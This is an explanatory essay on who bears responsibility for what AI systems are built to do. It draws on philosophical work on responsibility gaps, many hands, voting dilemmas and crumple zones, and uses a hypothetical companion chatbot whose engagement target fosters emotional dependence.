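# Who Is Responsible for What AI Is Built to Do: Technical Staff and Deployment Decision-Makers

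## Who decides what in an AI company

In most AI companies, the people who make a system more capable do not decide what it is for. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, train, optimise and test the systems. A deployment decision-maker is a person or body with the authority to set a system's goals or to approve its release or use. This may be an executive, a product head, a board or sometimes a customer. Many companies also employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce harms from the company's own systems.

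This arrangement leaves open who should answer when a system does harm. Engineers may say that they built what the company asked for, while an executive may say that the experts raised no objection, and both can be telling the truth. The problem is older than AI, but AI makes it harder. Porter, Ryan and colleagues point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that machine-learning systems reach their goals without an explicit set of instructions, so their makers are less certain than the makers of ordinary software about what the product will do.

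### One model from start to finish

A new model begins with a choice of purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the order of established safety standards, in which a company states the intended use, then its objectives, then the criteria by which it will later judge whether a risk is acceptable. An executive or product head usually chooses the purpose, using market data from analysts and feasibility estimates from technical staff. Technical staff have more say over the measure of success, because someone has to turn a purpose such as "be good company" into a number before anyone can train a model towards it.

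In US aviation, the regulator sets the limit of acceptable risk. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly set their own limits, and tend to state them as levels of capability that trigger extra safeguards rather than as a probability of harm.

The next stage is training, which OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides into pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from data, and post-training, in which it learns to use those patterns to give helpful answers. Technical staff make most of the choices at this stage, such as which data to leave out and which answers to reward. Developers also write specifications of how the model should behave, which guide engineers and the annotators who rate sample answers.

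Testing covers what the model can do and what harm it might cause. It includes red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Testers supply the evidence, and outside specialists may help them interpret it. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company can release the model. If not, it can add safeguards and test again, or halt. The company can also limit a release to a few customers at first, or offer the model only through its own servers.

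Companies also make a release decision when they give a system to their own staff, who often get the most advanced systems first. Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision than about public launches. Stelling, Murray and colleagues find in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that even for public launches, the published policies often leave it unclear who has the final say.

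Lawyers and policy staff draft the terms of use, which forbid certain purposes. A deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use and may not have built it, then adds its own purposes. After launch, automated detectors and human reviewers look for misuse and unexpected harm. The last decision is whether to withdraw the system. The risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, calls for procedures to decommission systems safely.

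A typical division of these decisions looks like this, though companies differ and in a small firm one person may fill a whole row.

| Step | Supplies evidence | Advises | Decides | Answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and measure of success | Product analysts, technical staff | Safety and policy staff | Executive or product head | The same person, to the board |
| Training | Technical staff | Safety staff | Research or engineering lead | That lead, to the executive |
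| Testing | Testers, outside specialists | Safety staff | Head of testing | Head of testing, for the accuracy of the results |
| Release | Testers, technical staff | Safety staff, lawyers | Executive, product head or board | The decision-maker, to the board; the company, to regulators and courts |
| Terms of use | Policy staff, lawyers | Safety staff | Executive | The company; the deployer, for its own use |
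| Monitoring | Detectors, reviewers, user complaints | Safety staff | Product head | Product head, to the executive |
| Withdrawal | Monitoring staff, outside reports | Technical staff, lawyers | Executive | Executive, to the board; the company, to customers |

NIST recommends that companies document these roles and that executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about development and deployment risks. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. An executive who receives a finished model and a page of passed tests therefore has less choice than the job title suggests.

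### Why companies divide the work

No one person knows enough to make every decision about how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. They wrote model answers, rated the system's replies and gave general guidance. An engineer can know how to retrain a model without having any training in how to answer someone in a manic episode. The clinicians did not always agree (agreement between raters ran from 71 to 77 per cent), so someone still had to choose between their views.

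Dividing decisions between executives and engineers also saves time, because work would stall if an executive had to approve every data filter or if every engineer could reopen the question of what the product is for. When the line of authority is clear, staff know whose approval counts and outsiders know whom to question. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that any workable arrangement needs identifiable people with defined authority to act.

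Separating the jobs of building and checking a model can be a safeguard, since people who have spent a year on a model have a stake in its passing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models that companies use internally, proposes that one team run the tests and apply the access controls while a separate board, perhaps including independent outside experts, oversees internal use. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also keep the jobs separate, but they object that different people build, check and stop models with no structure to connect them. They propose recording in writing, for each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened next. The argument for such a record relies on older practices in other fields, such as the cord that any worker on a Toyota line can pull to stop the factory.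 It is less clear whether such practices would work as well on a training run.

### Five senses of "responsible"

People who argue about AI often use "responsible" in different senses without noticing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causation, liability and mental capacity. Porter and colleagues adapt his scheme to AI and assume that the adults concerned have mental capacity. Van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish accountability, blameworthiness and liability in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Five senses matter for AI companies, and a person can be responsible in any one of them without being responsible in the others.

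The broadest sense of responsibility is having caused something. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It need not be the main cause. Suppose an annotator gives honest ratings that happen to make a chatbot slightly more flattering. She helped cause the flattery, but nobody had asked her to watch for it, she owes no one an explanation, she could not have foreseen it, and no court would make her pay damages.

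Role responsibility is the set of tasks and outcomes that a person must look after because of their position. A tester whose job is to check a model for weapons advice has this responsibility before anything goes wrong. It is the only kind of responsibility she has if she does the job well, no harm follows, and nobody asks to see her results. Porter and colleagues add that, to assign a role fairly, the company should state the task clearly, fit it to the context, make it achievable, and avoid conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer's role is badly designed if the deadline leaves no time to make the product safe.

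Accountability, in the definition that Bovens (2007) gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a safety report does not meet the definition if no particular body can question the company about it. A new chief executive may have to explain to a parliamentary committee a release that her predecessor approved. She did not cause it, had no task in it, and deserves no blame for it, but she must answer the questions and her career may suffer. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserving blame, so the same word has two meanings in this literature.)

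Porter and colleagues hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or a standard of care. An executive who understands a credible warning and ships the product anyway to protect a bonus meets all four conditions if the harm follows. People can also deserve blame for conduct that harms nobody. Suppose an engineer's friend hears of a dangerous flaw and keeps quiet because he would enjoy seeing the company embarrassed, but the engineers find the flaw themselves the next morning. His silence was wrong even though he caused no harm, had no assigned task, was accountable to no forum and broke no law.

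Legal liability means that a court can impose a penalty or order compensation. To establish negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty. But an employer can also owe compensation for an employee's negligence without being at fault itself, for example when it properly trained and supervised an engineer who was careless anyway. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that such vicarious responsibility does not require any causal contribution.

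These senses are distinct but related. Causing a harm is normally necessary for blame or liability, but never sufficient for either. Confusing the senses can lead people to assign all responsibility to whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues recount that she alone was held criminally liable, although investigators had documented engineering failures at the company.

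### Ends, means and a harm on nobody's list

Ends are the purposes people build or use a system for, and means are the technical ways of serving those purposes. The two are easy to define but harder to tell apart in a product meeting, as a hypothetical case shows.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to as they would to a friend. Its executives want growth, so they set a target of raising the share of users who return each week from 40 to 50 per cent. Engineers train the model by rewarding the kinds of answer that bring people back. It learns to remember small things users confide, ask how a job interview went, and sound a little hurt when someone says goodnight. The share reaches 51 per cent. Testers check the model against the company's fixed list of harms, which covers weapons instructions, encouragement of self-harm, sexual content involving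 minors and leaks of personal data, and the model passes. The product head approves the release because the model has met the target and passed the tests. Some months later, a number of users have stopped seeing friends and cannot get through a bad evening without the chatbot, a form of emotional dependence that nobody had listed as a harm to test for.

The executives would have said that their goal was a product people liked, and that memory, tone and reward were means to it. The weekly return rate started as a measure of whether people liked the product, but once the engineers trained the model to increase it, it became in practice the model's purpose. An engineer could have proposed another measure, such as the share of users who say a month later that the conversations helped them. That would have changed the goal, but the others at the meeting would probably have treated it as a technical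 detail.

Emotional dependence is an unowned risk here, meaning a foreseeable harm that no identifiable person has both the duty and the authority to prevent. The testers had to check the list but had no authority to add to it. The product head could have delayed the release, but nobody had made dependence part of his job. The engineers could have softened the reward, but they would then have missed the target their managers had set. *What's my role?* names several ways assigning tasks can fail: the company assigns a task to nobody, gives it to two people, or never tells the person who has it. When two teams share a task, it can go undone if each trusts the other to do it.

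The definition depends on the word "foreseeable", and the evidence that this harm is foreseeable is fairly good. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), which analyses real conversation logs, concludes that training a chatbot to be more responsive and satisfying can also deepen emotional attachment to it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one user describes having a panic attack on waking to find the site down. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) records 25 instances in which emotional dependence occurred together with harm in the relationship between user and chatbot. These accounts show that the pattern exists but reveal little about how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, though OpenAI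 warns that its figures are uncertain and may change. At that rate, a service with a million weekly users would have about 1,500 such users, and a product that offers companionship might well have more.

OpenAI's tests offer a partial parallel. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, and it created a new test set for the purpose. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model complied with the company's policy 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5, which was already in public use. OpenAI selected conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 50 per cent figure does not show how the model behaved in ordinary use, and the company was grading its own product. OpenAI had worked on emotional reliance before this change, so a company can study a harm without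 making a test for it a standard part of every release.

The product head in the invented example approved the release and answers for whatever it does, so the risk arguably had an owner. That is a reasonable rule about accountability, and it fits NIST's advice about executive leadership, but it gives nobody a reason to look for dependence before the launch, when looking would have helped. Longer lists of risks help only with harms that somebody has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on severe risks from their most capable models, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to search for unknown risks. Those policies concern catastrophes, so most of them would not cover harm to a lonely user anyway.

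The imaginary company could appoint a risk owner, a named person who manages the risk of dependence and is accountable for it. But if this person cannot change the weekly target or delay a launch, the appointment only gives the company someone to blame. Even with a good appointment, the harm would come from many people's combined work, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

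## How responsibility can go missing in a group

The phrase "many hands" comes from *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), a study of government by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. He argued that because many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for the result. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so voluntarily.

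These two questions rule out several familiar excuses. An engineer who trained a harmful model may say that a colleague would have done it if she had refused. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that the colleague could say the same, and so could the next person, until nobody is responsible for something that somebody did. An executive may say she did not know, but Thompson does not require her to have foreseen the particular mistake. If the company pushes people to finish quickly, she should expect some of them to skip precautions. People who say they had no choice usually had options they disliked. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could still have made the companies spend more on safety.

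Thompson grants that part of the problem remains. The damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can seem far greater than all the individual mistakes put together. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible example. But probably no blame is missing in such cases. A driver who glances at his phone may hit a kerb or a child, and many people think the carelessness is equally bad either way. On that view, several small faults can together cause a disaster without any blame being missing.

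### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for what computers do: many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability, in which software companies disclaim responsibility in their terms of service. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates her list for machine learning.

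Many people already contributed to ordinary software. No one in a company makes every development decision, separate groups write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds further choices. Some people frame the task and select the data, others pick the type of model, and others run the training many times and keep the version with the best score. A bias in the data can grow during this process. Many companies also start from a model that another company trained, which adds the work of many more people. If that other company did not say clearly what the model was suitable for, it may share the fault. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

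Programmers have long excused bugs as unavoidable, though with better debugging tools, some of these excuses now amount to admitting negligence. The excuse is stronger for machine learning, because even a well-built statistical model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. Among 10,000 patients, its makers would expect about 600 wrong results, and they could tell any patient who received one that her error was among those expected. If accuracy later fell to 90 per cent, there would be 1,000 wrong results, 400 more than expected. No single patient could show that her error was one of the extra 400, so someone would have to track the total to notice the fault.

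Blaming the computer is a simpler mistake. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps to cause a death but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues similarly dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from developers, owners and operators.

Most of these barriers make it hard to identify the person responsible, and good records would help an investigator find them. A responsibility void, however, is a harmful group outcome for which no member meets the conditions for being responsible, so even an investigator who knew every fact would find no one responsible.

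### Conditions that every member can fail

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, state the conditions for responsibility precisely enough to test. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if and only if she chose her action autonomously, the action was a cause of the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Like Porter and colleagues, they count an action as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

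The last condition is that she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome, or in their terms one with a higher "avoidance potential", whether or not she could have prevented the outcome. In symbols, a person who chose action *s* is responsible for outcome *A* if *s* helped to cause *A* and some reasonable alternative *s′* satisfies ρ(*s′*, *A*) > ρ(*s*, *A*), where ρ is the avoidance potential. An alternative is reasonable only if others could fairly demand it. Others could not fairly demand that a driver refuse to surrender his car to an armed man, so the driver is not responsible if the man then uses it in a bank robbery.

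Every member of a group can fail this condition at once. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, describe two friends who have agreed to meet but forgot to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Each choice helped to cause the failed meeting, but neither friend had a better option, so neither is responsible for it. (They may be responsible for not settling the place the day before.)

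Responsibility for risk can go missing in a similar way. Suppose ten teams each build one part of a system, and each accepts a 1 per cent chance that its part will cause a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Each team approved only its own 1 per cent risk, and nobody asked any of them whether the combined risk was acceptable.

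The figure assumes that the parts fail independently. The chance of at least one failure would be 1 per cent if a shared flaw meant that all ten parts always failed together, and 10 per cent if no two could ever fail together. A team that looks only at its own part cannot tell which of these cases applies.

Suppose the company would have refused any total risk above 5 per cent, and that each team counts as one person. Five teams at 1 per cent each produce a joint risk of 4.9 per cent, and six produce 5.9 per cent. Each of the ten teams therefore belongs to some group of six that was enough to break the limit but would not have been without it. In that sense each team helped to cause the excess, even though none could have prevented it alone, because the other nine would still have produced a joint risk of about 8.6 per cent if one team had cut its own risk to zero. All ten are responsible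 if they knew about one another's risks and could reasonably have made their parts safer.

Each of them can also bear more than a tenth of the responsibility. Braham and van Hees similarly conclude that when herders ruin a common pasture, each herder whose grazing contributed, and who could reasonably have kept fewer animals, is responsible for the ruin. They do not divide responsibility into shares, and they point out that some philosophers deny that it is a fixed sum to be divided. So several people can each be fully responsible for one outcome, which defeats many claims that no one is responsible because many people were involved.

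The reply fails if each team had good reason to believe that the other nine parts were perfectly safe. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void, a situation in which every member acts on a justified but false belief. In 2011 they argued that such voids require unusual conditions and are unlikely in committees, but they later conceded that this argument is not very convincing outside committees. Committee members at least know that they are deciding something together, whereas ten engineering teams may never see one another's figures. But a team that could have learned the other figures by sending one message could hardly claim that its ignorance was justified.

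### Voting on the reasons or on the release

A group can lose track of responsibility even when its members meet and know all the facts. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to release a model. They agree that the company should release it only if the tests are adequate and the safeguards hold.

| Reviewer | Are the tests adequate? | Do the safeguards hold? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
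| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reviewers vote separately on whether the tests are adequate and whether the safeguards hold, each claim wins by two to one and the company releases the model, although two of the three reviewers oppose release. If they vote directly on release, the company holds the model back. But a product head who then asks what to fix will get no answer that a majority supports, because most reviewers think the tests are adequate and most think the safeguards hold.

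Philip Pettit called this pattern the discursive dilemma, and he and Christian List used it to argue that groups can have responsibilities their members lack, as Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) recount in *The problem of no hands*. Voting on the claims gives the group consistent reasons, which is valuable if it must explain itself to a regulator, while voting on the conclusion respects what most reviewers think the company should do. If the company could not easily undo a release, there is a good case for taking both votes and going ahead only if both favour it. This would cause some needless delays, but it would also show the reviewers disagreements that either vote alone would hide.

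In this example at least one person must favour the release, because two majorities require at least four "yes" votes from three people, so somebody must vote "yes" twice. With three claims, the group can do what every member opposes. In Pettit's example, three employees decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. Under the rules, they will do so if a majority finds that the danger is serious, that the device works, and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different claim, so every claim passes by two to one, and the pay cut goes through although all three think it is unjustified. Pettit concludes that their families can blame only the group, because each employee can truthfully say they opposed the cut.

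Braham and van Hees disagree, because each employee could have voted "no" on all three claims and so done more to avoid the cut. If others could fairly have asked the employees to vote against their own beliefs, all three are responsible; otherwise, none is. Braham and van Hees are more willing to ask this of people who disagree about values or interests than of experts an organisation chose for their factual knowledge.

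Release reviewers are usually experts of that kind. If Ben calls the tests inadequate when he believes they are adequate, he may stop the release, but he also puts a false finding on record, and engineers may spend a month repairing tests that worked. So it is often unfair to demand insincere votes from reviewers, and Pettit's void is a real possibility for them. But Ben could also have told the executive that he opposed the release, or asked for a vote on the conclusion. Braham and van Hees warn that the result depends on which options the model includes, and a real reviewer nearly always has options beyond those in the voting rules.

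Their account also implies, oddly, that Ana may not be responsible, even though she wanted the release and voted for it. If a sincere vote was her only reasonable option, she had no alternative either. Excusing her seems too generous if she skimmed the test results. Other philosophers hold that people can also be answerable for mistaken beliefs, and a company can ask its reviewers to read the evidence before they vote.

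Duijf and Van De Putte show that some rules allow a void even when everyone is free to vote insincerely. In their example, three experts advise a government on a farming policy. The government will adopt the policy only if it creates no serious inequality among farmers and produces a food surplus if the country needs one and no surplus if it doesn't. All three experts report that the policy will create no serious inequality, that it will produce a surplus, and that the country does not need one, so the government rejects it. No expert could have cast a vote that was clearly better at avoiding this result, because a "yes" on surplus counts for the policy if the country needs more food and against it otherwise.

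This proves that such voids are logically possible, although the rule in the example was meant to produce that rejection. Duijf and Van De Putte also prove that voids cannot arise if a "yes" on a given claim always favours the same outcome. The rule for releasing the model meets this condition, since adequate tests and working safeguards can only count in favour of release. Most sensible release rules probably do too, so insincere voting matters more in practice than these voids.

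### One decision-maker, or the whole company

A company might try to avoid voids, where no one is responsible for an outcome, by letting one person decide everything. Braham and van Hees explain the appeal of this in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They prove that any decision procedure without a dictator, meaning someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do, will sometimes leave a void or fragment responsibility. Responsibility is fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it.

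A chief executive who can stop any release is not a dictator in this sense, because she cannot make an unsafe model safe by deciding that it is. She may be responsible for the launch date while a tester is responsible for a gap in the tests. Braham and van Hees think this fragmentation is usually acceptable and certainly better than a void. But it is harder for outsiders, who must work out who is responsible for which part and judge which was worse.

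Pettit would hold the company itself responsible. Otherwise, he warns, members could arrange things so that the group does harm and nobody is held responsible. The company also has the most money for compensation and the most power to reform itself. Thompson adds that a court can fine a company without first settling whether it is a moral agent. He objects to holding only the company responsible, because employees and owners bear the cost whether or not they did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* contrasts this worry about injustice with the worry that harms really caused by a whole group may be hard to prevent if nobody can hold groups responsible.

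In the case of the ten teams, holding the company responsible works well after a failure, because the victims can demand compensation without proving which team knew what. It works less well before a failure, because it doesn't give any employee the job of adding up the ten risks. The prospect of a large fine may lead the directors to give someone that job, but prevention then depends on that person.

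Another answer is to blame whoever designed the procedure. The person who told the reviewers to vote on each claim determined what happened to the model, perhaps without realising it. Thompson thinks that people who know about a faulty structure and have the power to change it are responsible for the harm if they fail to do so. But he recognises that this brings back the problem of many hands, because an organisation's procedures often develop over many years, some of their designers have left, and the people who noticed the fault may have lacked the power to fix it. The employees in Pettit's example could reasonably say that they did not foresee the effect of their rules. A company that sets up a release board now has less excuse, because Pettit described the dilemma in 2001.

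### Blame for the nearest person

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an accident despite having little control over the automated system that caused it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) took the term from cars, whose front ends crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. In the cases she describes, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

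Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives airline pilots as an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of the flight, but US rules make the pilots legally responsible throughout. This is reasonable because passengers want someone on board with the duty and training to take over. But the rule becomes unfair when the pilots could not have understood or corrected what the software was doing in the time they had.

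In a crumple zone, unlike a void, somebody takes the blame, though often somebody else deserves it. But a crumple zone can conceal a void. Suppose the seventh of the ten teams builds the part that fails. Investigators will find an engineer on that team who signed a form accepting the risk, and they may stop there. The other nine teams accepted the same risk, but their parts happened not to fail. If the company disciplines the engineer and changes nothing else, the next version will have the same 9.6 per cent chance of failure.

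Under Elish's idea, the person nearest an accident can still be at fault. The safety driver in the Uber case was negligent, and a reviewer who signs a report without reading it deserves blame even if her managers deserve more. The useful questions are what the person could have known, what she could have done in the time available, and whether anyone with more control has escaped attention. A company creates a crumple zone in advance when it appoints a risk owner who has no power to delay a launch.

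### Duties assigned beforehand

Thompson himself proposes assigning responsibility in advance. After a failure, investigators should separate individual errors from defects in the organisation. The organisation should then name particular people to monitor its structure and fix any defects or recommend fixes. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure, even if many people contributed to it. Thompson admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

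With the ten teams, the overseer would collect their figures and check whether any failures could have a common cause. If the company wanted a total risk of 1 per cent and the parts were independent, she would have to hold each team to about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of what it had been allowing itself. No team could have worked out that limit from its own figures. With the reviewers, she would notice that the votes on the claims conflicted with the votes on release, and she would ask the reviewers to talk again before anyone acted on either result. She would need the authority to delay the release in the meantime.

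The initial investigation is often the weak point. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report but deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairmen later said a list of names would have blown the commission apart. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks such a report is a poor guide for later officials, who need to know which failures came from the system and which from the people running it.

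He also thinks overseers should be both independent and well informed, but these aims conflict. People learn how an organisation really works by spending years in it and making friends who tell them things. An engineer who has worked with all ten teams will know which of the 1 per cent estimates are guesses, but she may find it harder than an outsider to tell her friends that their part is not safe enough.

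## Whether specialists may leave ends to others

Thompson's overseer has to ask awkward questions because the organisation gave her that duty, which most technical staff don't have. If an engineer on the imaginary companion chatbot were asked whether a machine should try to bring lonely people back every week, she could answer that the purpose is not hers to decide. She might say that tools are neutral, that she has no expertise about purposes, that other people have the authority to choose them, or that someone else would do the work anyway. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

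### Neutral tools

People can use most technologies well or badly. Those who think technology is neutral argue that because the user chooses how to use it, the user is responsible for that use and the builder is not. Some engineers say much the same in interviews.

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015), a cryptographer, denies that the builder leaves the choice of ends open. He argues that technologies often have strong built-in tendencies, so people should ask whom they help and harm as well as how they work. He compares two papers from the early 1980s. In one, David Chaum showed how to hide who is emailing whom from someone watching the network. The sender wraps an email in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of relays. Each relay removes one layer, collects a batch of messages, and sends them on in a different order. In the other, Shafi Goldwasser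 and Silvio Micali developed a mathematically precise way to define and prove the security of encryption.

By 2015 Chaum's paper and Goldwasser and Micali's paper each had roughly 4,000 citations. But the ten most cited papers that drew on Chaum appeared in none of the same journals or conferences as the ten that drew on Goldwasser and Micali. Rogaway concludes that academic cryptographers pushed aside the problem that mattered most for ordinary people's privacy. The citations are good evidence that two separate research communities formed, but weaker evidence of why. Rogaway points out that other researchers later treated Chaum's problem rigorously, which suggests that it was not too vague for mathematicians.

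Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, raised a similar worry about speech recognition in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He expected machines that understood speech to make it much easier to monitor people's conversations. The same machines can take dictation for someone who cannot type. But they help a government far more with listening to a million telephone calls than with listening to one, because it could always have paid a clerk to listen to a single call.

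A defender of neutrality can reply that general methods hardly favour any use. A faster way to multiply matrices helps almost everyone who uses a computer, and Rogaway grants that it can be impossible to foresee whether a line of work will do good or harm. This is a fair excuse for a mathematician who finds such a method, but a poor one for an engineer who trains a chatbot to sound hurt when someone says goodnight, because that behaviour has little use except to keep people talking.

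Builders also often know who will use their work. In *Not Without Us* (1986), Weizenbaum thought it virtually certain that the armed forces would adopt any technical result they could use, and concluded that technical workers had a duty to ask about the end use. Even if a tool is neutral, an engineer who knows what the only customer will do with it can hardly treat its use as a separate matter. The customer chose the use, but Braham and van Hees argued that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's.

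### Competence

The physicists who advised the US government on using the atomic bomb in 1945 claimed no special competence in political questions. Many specialists reason the same way. They argue that their training taught them about means, that whether a purpose is worth pursuing is a moral or political question, and that people should leave questions to those competent to answer them. The literary theorist Stanley Fish advises academics to do their own jobs and not confuse them with saving the world. Rogaway replies that nobody particularly expects literary theory to change the world, whereas scientists and engineers do change it.

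Even if engineers have no expertise about purposes, executives may not have any either. A product head who studied marketing probably knows no more than an engineer about how much loneliness is acceptable in exchange for growth. If neither is an expert, competence is no reason to prefer one's judgment to the other's.

Engineers know things that are needed to choose a purpose sensibly. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of the first atomic test in 1945 in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Several physicists had realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was infinitesimal. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, let alone ruled it out. If the physicists had left all the consequences to the generals, the generals would not have known to ask about this one.

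Still, engineers can know what might happen without knowing how much it matters. Most AI engineers are well paid and live in a few cities, and other people have no reason to accept their view of what makes a good life. So engineers should not have the final say on what a system is for merely because they understand how it works. But they should tell the decision-maker what they know, and they cannot pick out the relevant facts unless they know the system's purpose. A tester who doesn't know that a chatbot's customers are lonely may not report that its replies sound sulky.

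### Authority

The classic defence of leaving ends to those in authority comes from the sociologist Max Weber's *Politics as Vocation* (1919). Weber holds that civil servants should object to an order that seems wrong, but that if their superiors insist, their honour lies in carrying it out conscientiously, as if they agreed with it. He thought the whole apparatus would fall to pieces without this discipline. A political leader has the opposite duty, to take personal responsibility for what he does and never pass it to anyone else.

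Officials in a democracy have a further reason to obey. A clerk who acts on his own convictions against a lawful order takes a power that nobody gave him, because voters can remove a minister but not a clerk who quietly ignores her.

Weber's rule excuses the official only if the leader takes responsibility for the order. Weber was complaining that Germany had repeatedly put officials in leading positions, where they became irresponsible politicians. An AI company has the same problem if its engineers obey like Weber's officials and its executive then says that the experts raised no objection. The engineers also need a way to get their objections to someone who can change the order. If they can complain only to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, they have not had the hearing that Weber's rule requires.

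The argument is weaker for companies than for governments. Executives are usually appointed by a board that shareholders elect, so the users of a companion chatbot cannot vote any of them out. Defenders of executive authority can answer that nobody elected the engineers either. An engineer who secretly weakens the chatbot's reward because she dislikes the weekly target replaces one unelected person's purpose with another's, and makes it harder to find out who chose it. That is a good argument against sabotage, but not against an engineer openly asking to work on something else, because the executive can still go ahead without her.

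Some orders are so bad that carrying them out is wrong even after recording an objection. Rogaway recalls that defendants at Nuremberg, who included doctors and scientists tried for lethal experiments on prisoners, repeatedly pleaded that they had followed orders, and that the plea almost always failed. These cases show that there is a limit, but the crimes are so remote from an ordinary product launch that they do little to show where it lies.

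### Replaceability

An engineer may accept that the purpose is bad and still say that refusing would change nothing, because the company would hire someone else. Rogaway gives evidence for this view, though he finds it depressing. He writes that throughout the Cold War, US companies had no difficulty recruiting the hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers who built weapons systems.

Thompson replied that every possible replacement could make the same excuse. Weizenbaum answered more bluntly that the excuse would justify any crime, such as robbing a sleeping drunk because another thief would soon come along. Both replies show that a wrong act is still wrong even if someone else would have done it, but they leave open what good the engineer's refusal would do.

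An engineer's refusal to join a project would probably have a small effect. Suppose five engineers refuse, and the company fills four of the places but leaves the fifth empty for a year. On average, the project loses a fifth of a year of one engineer's work for each refusal. That is a small amount, but if the project would do great harm, preventing that much work may matter more than anything else the engineer could do that year. The project would lose more if the specialist's skills were scarce or if a group refused together.

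A conscientious person may also have a reason to take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams described an unemployed chemist, George, who is offered work in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George hates such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue it with more zeal. Williams thought George could still rightly refuse, because a person has a special responsibility for what he himself does. The case for accepting depends on how George behaves afterwards. If he works as hard as his rival would have, for fear of losing his position, he does nothing to slow the development of the weapons.

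### A 10 per cent chance of danger

The arguments from competence and authority both assume that specialists can do their own part of the work without deciding what matters. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they cannot. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require stronger evidence than declaring that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

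Rudner saw the same choice in statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect when there is none. He quotes a textbook that says there is nothing sacred about the usual levels.

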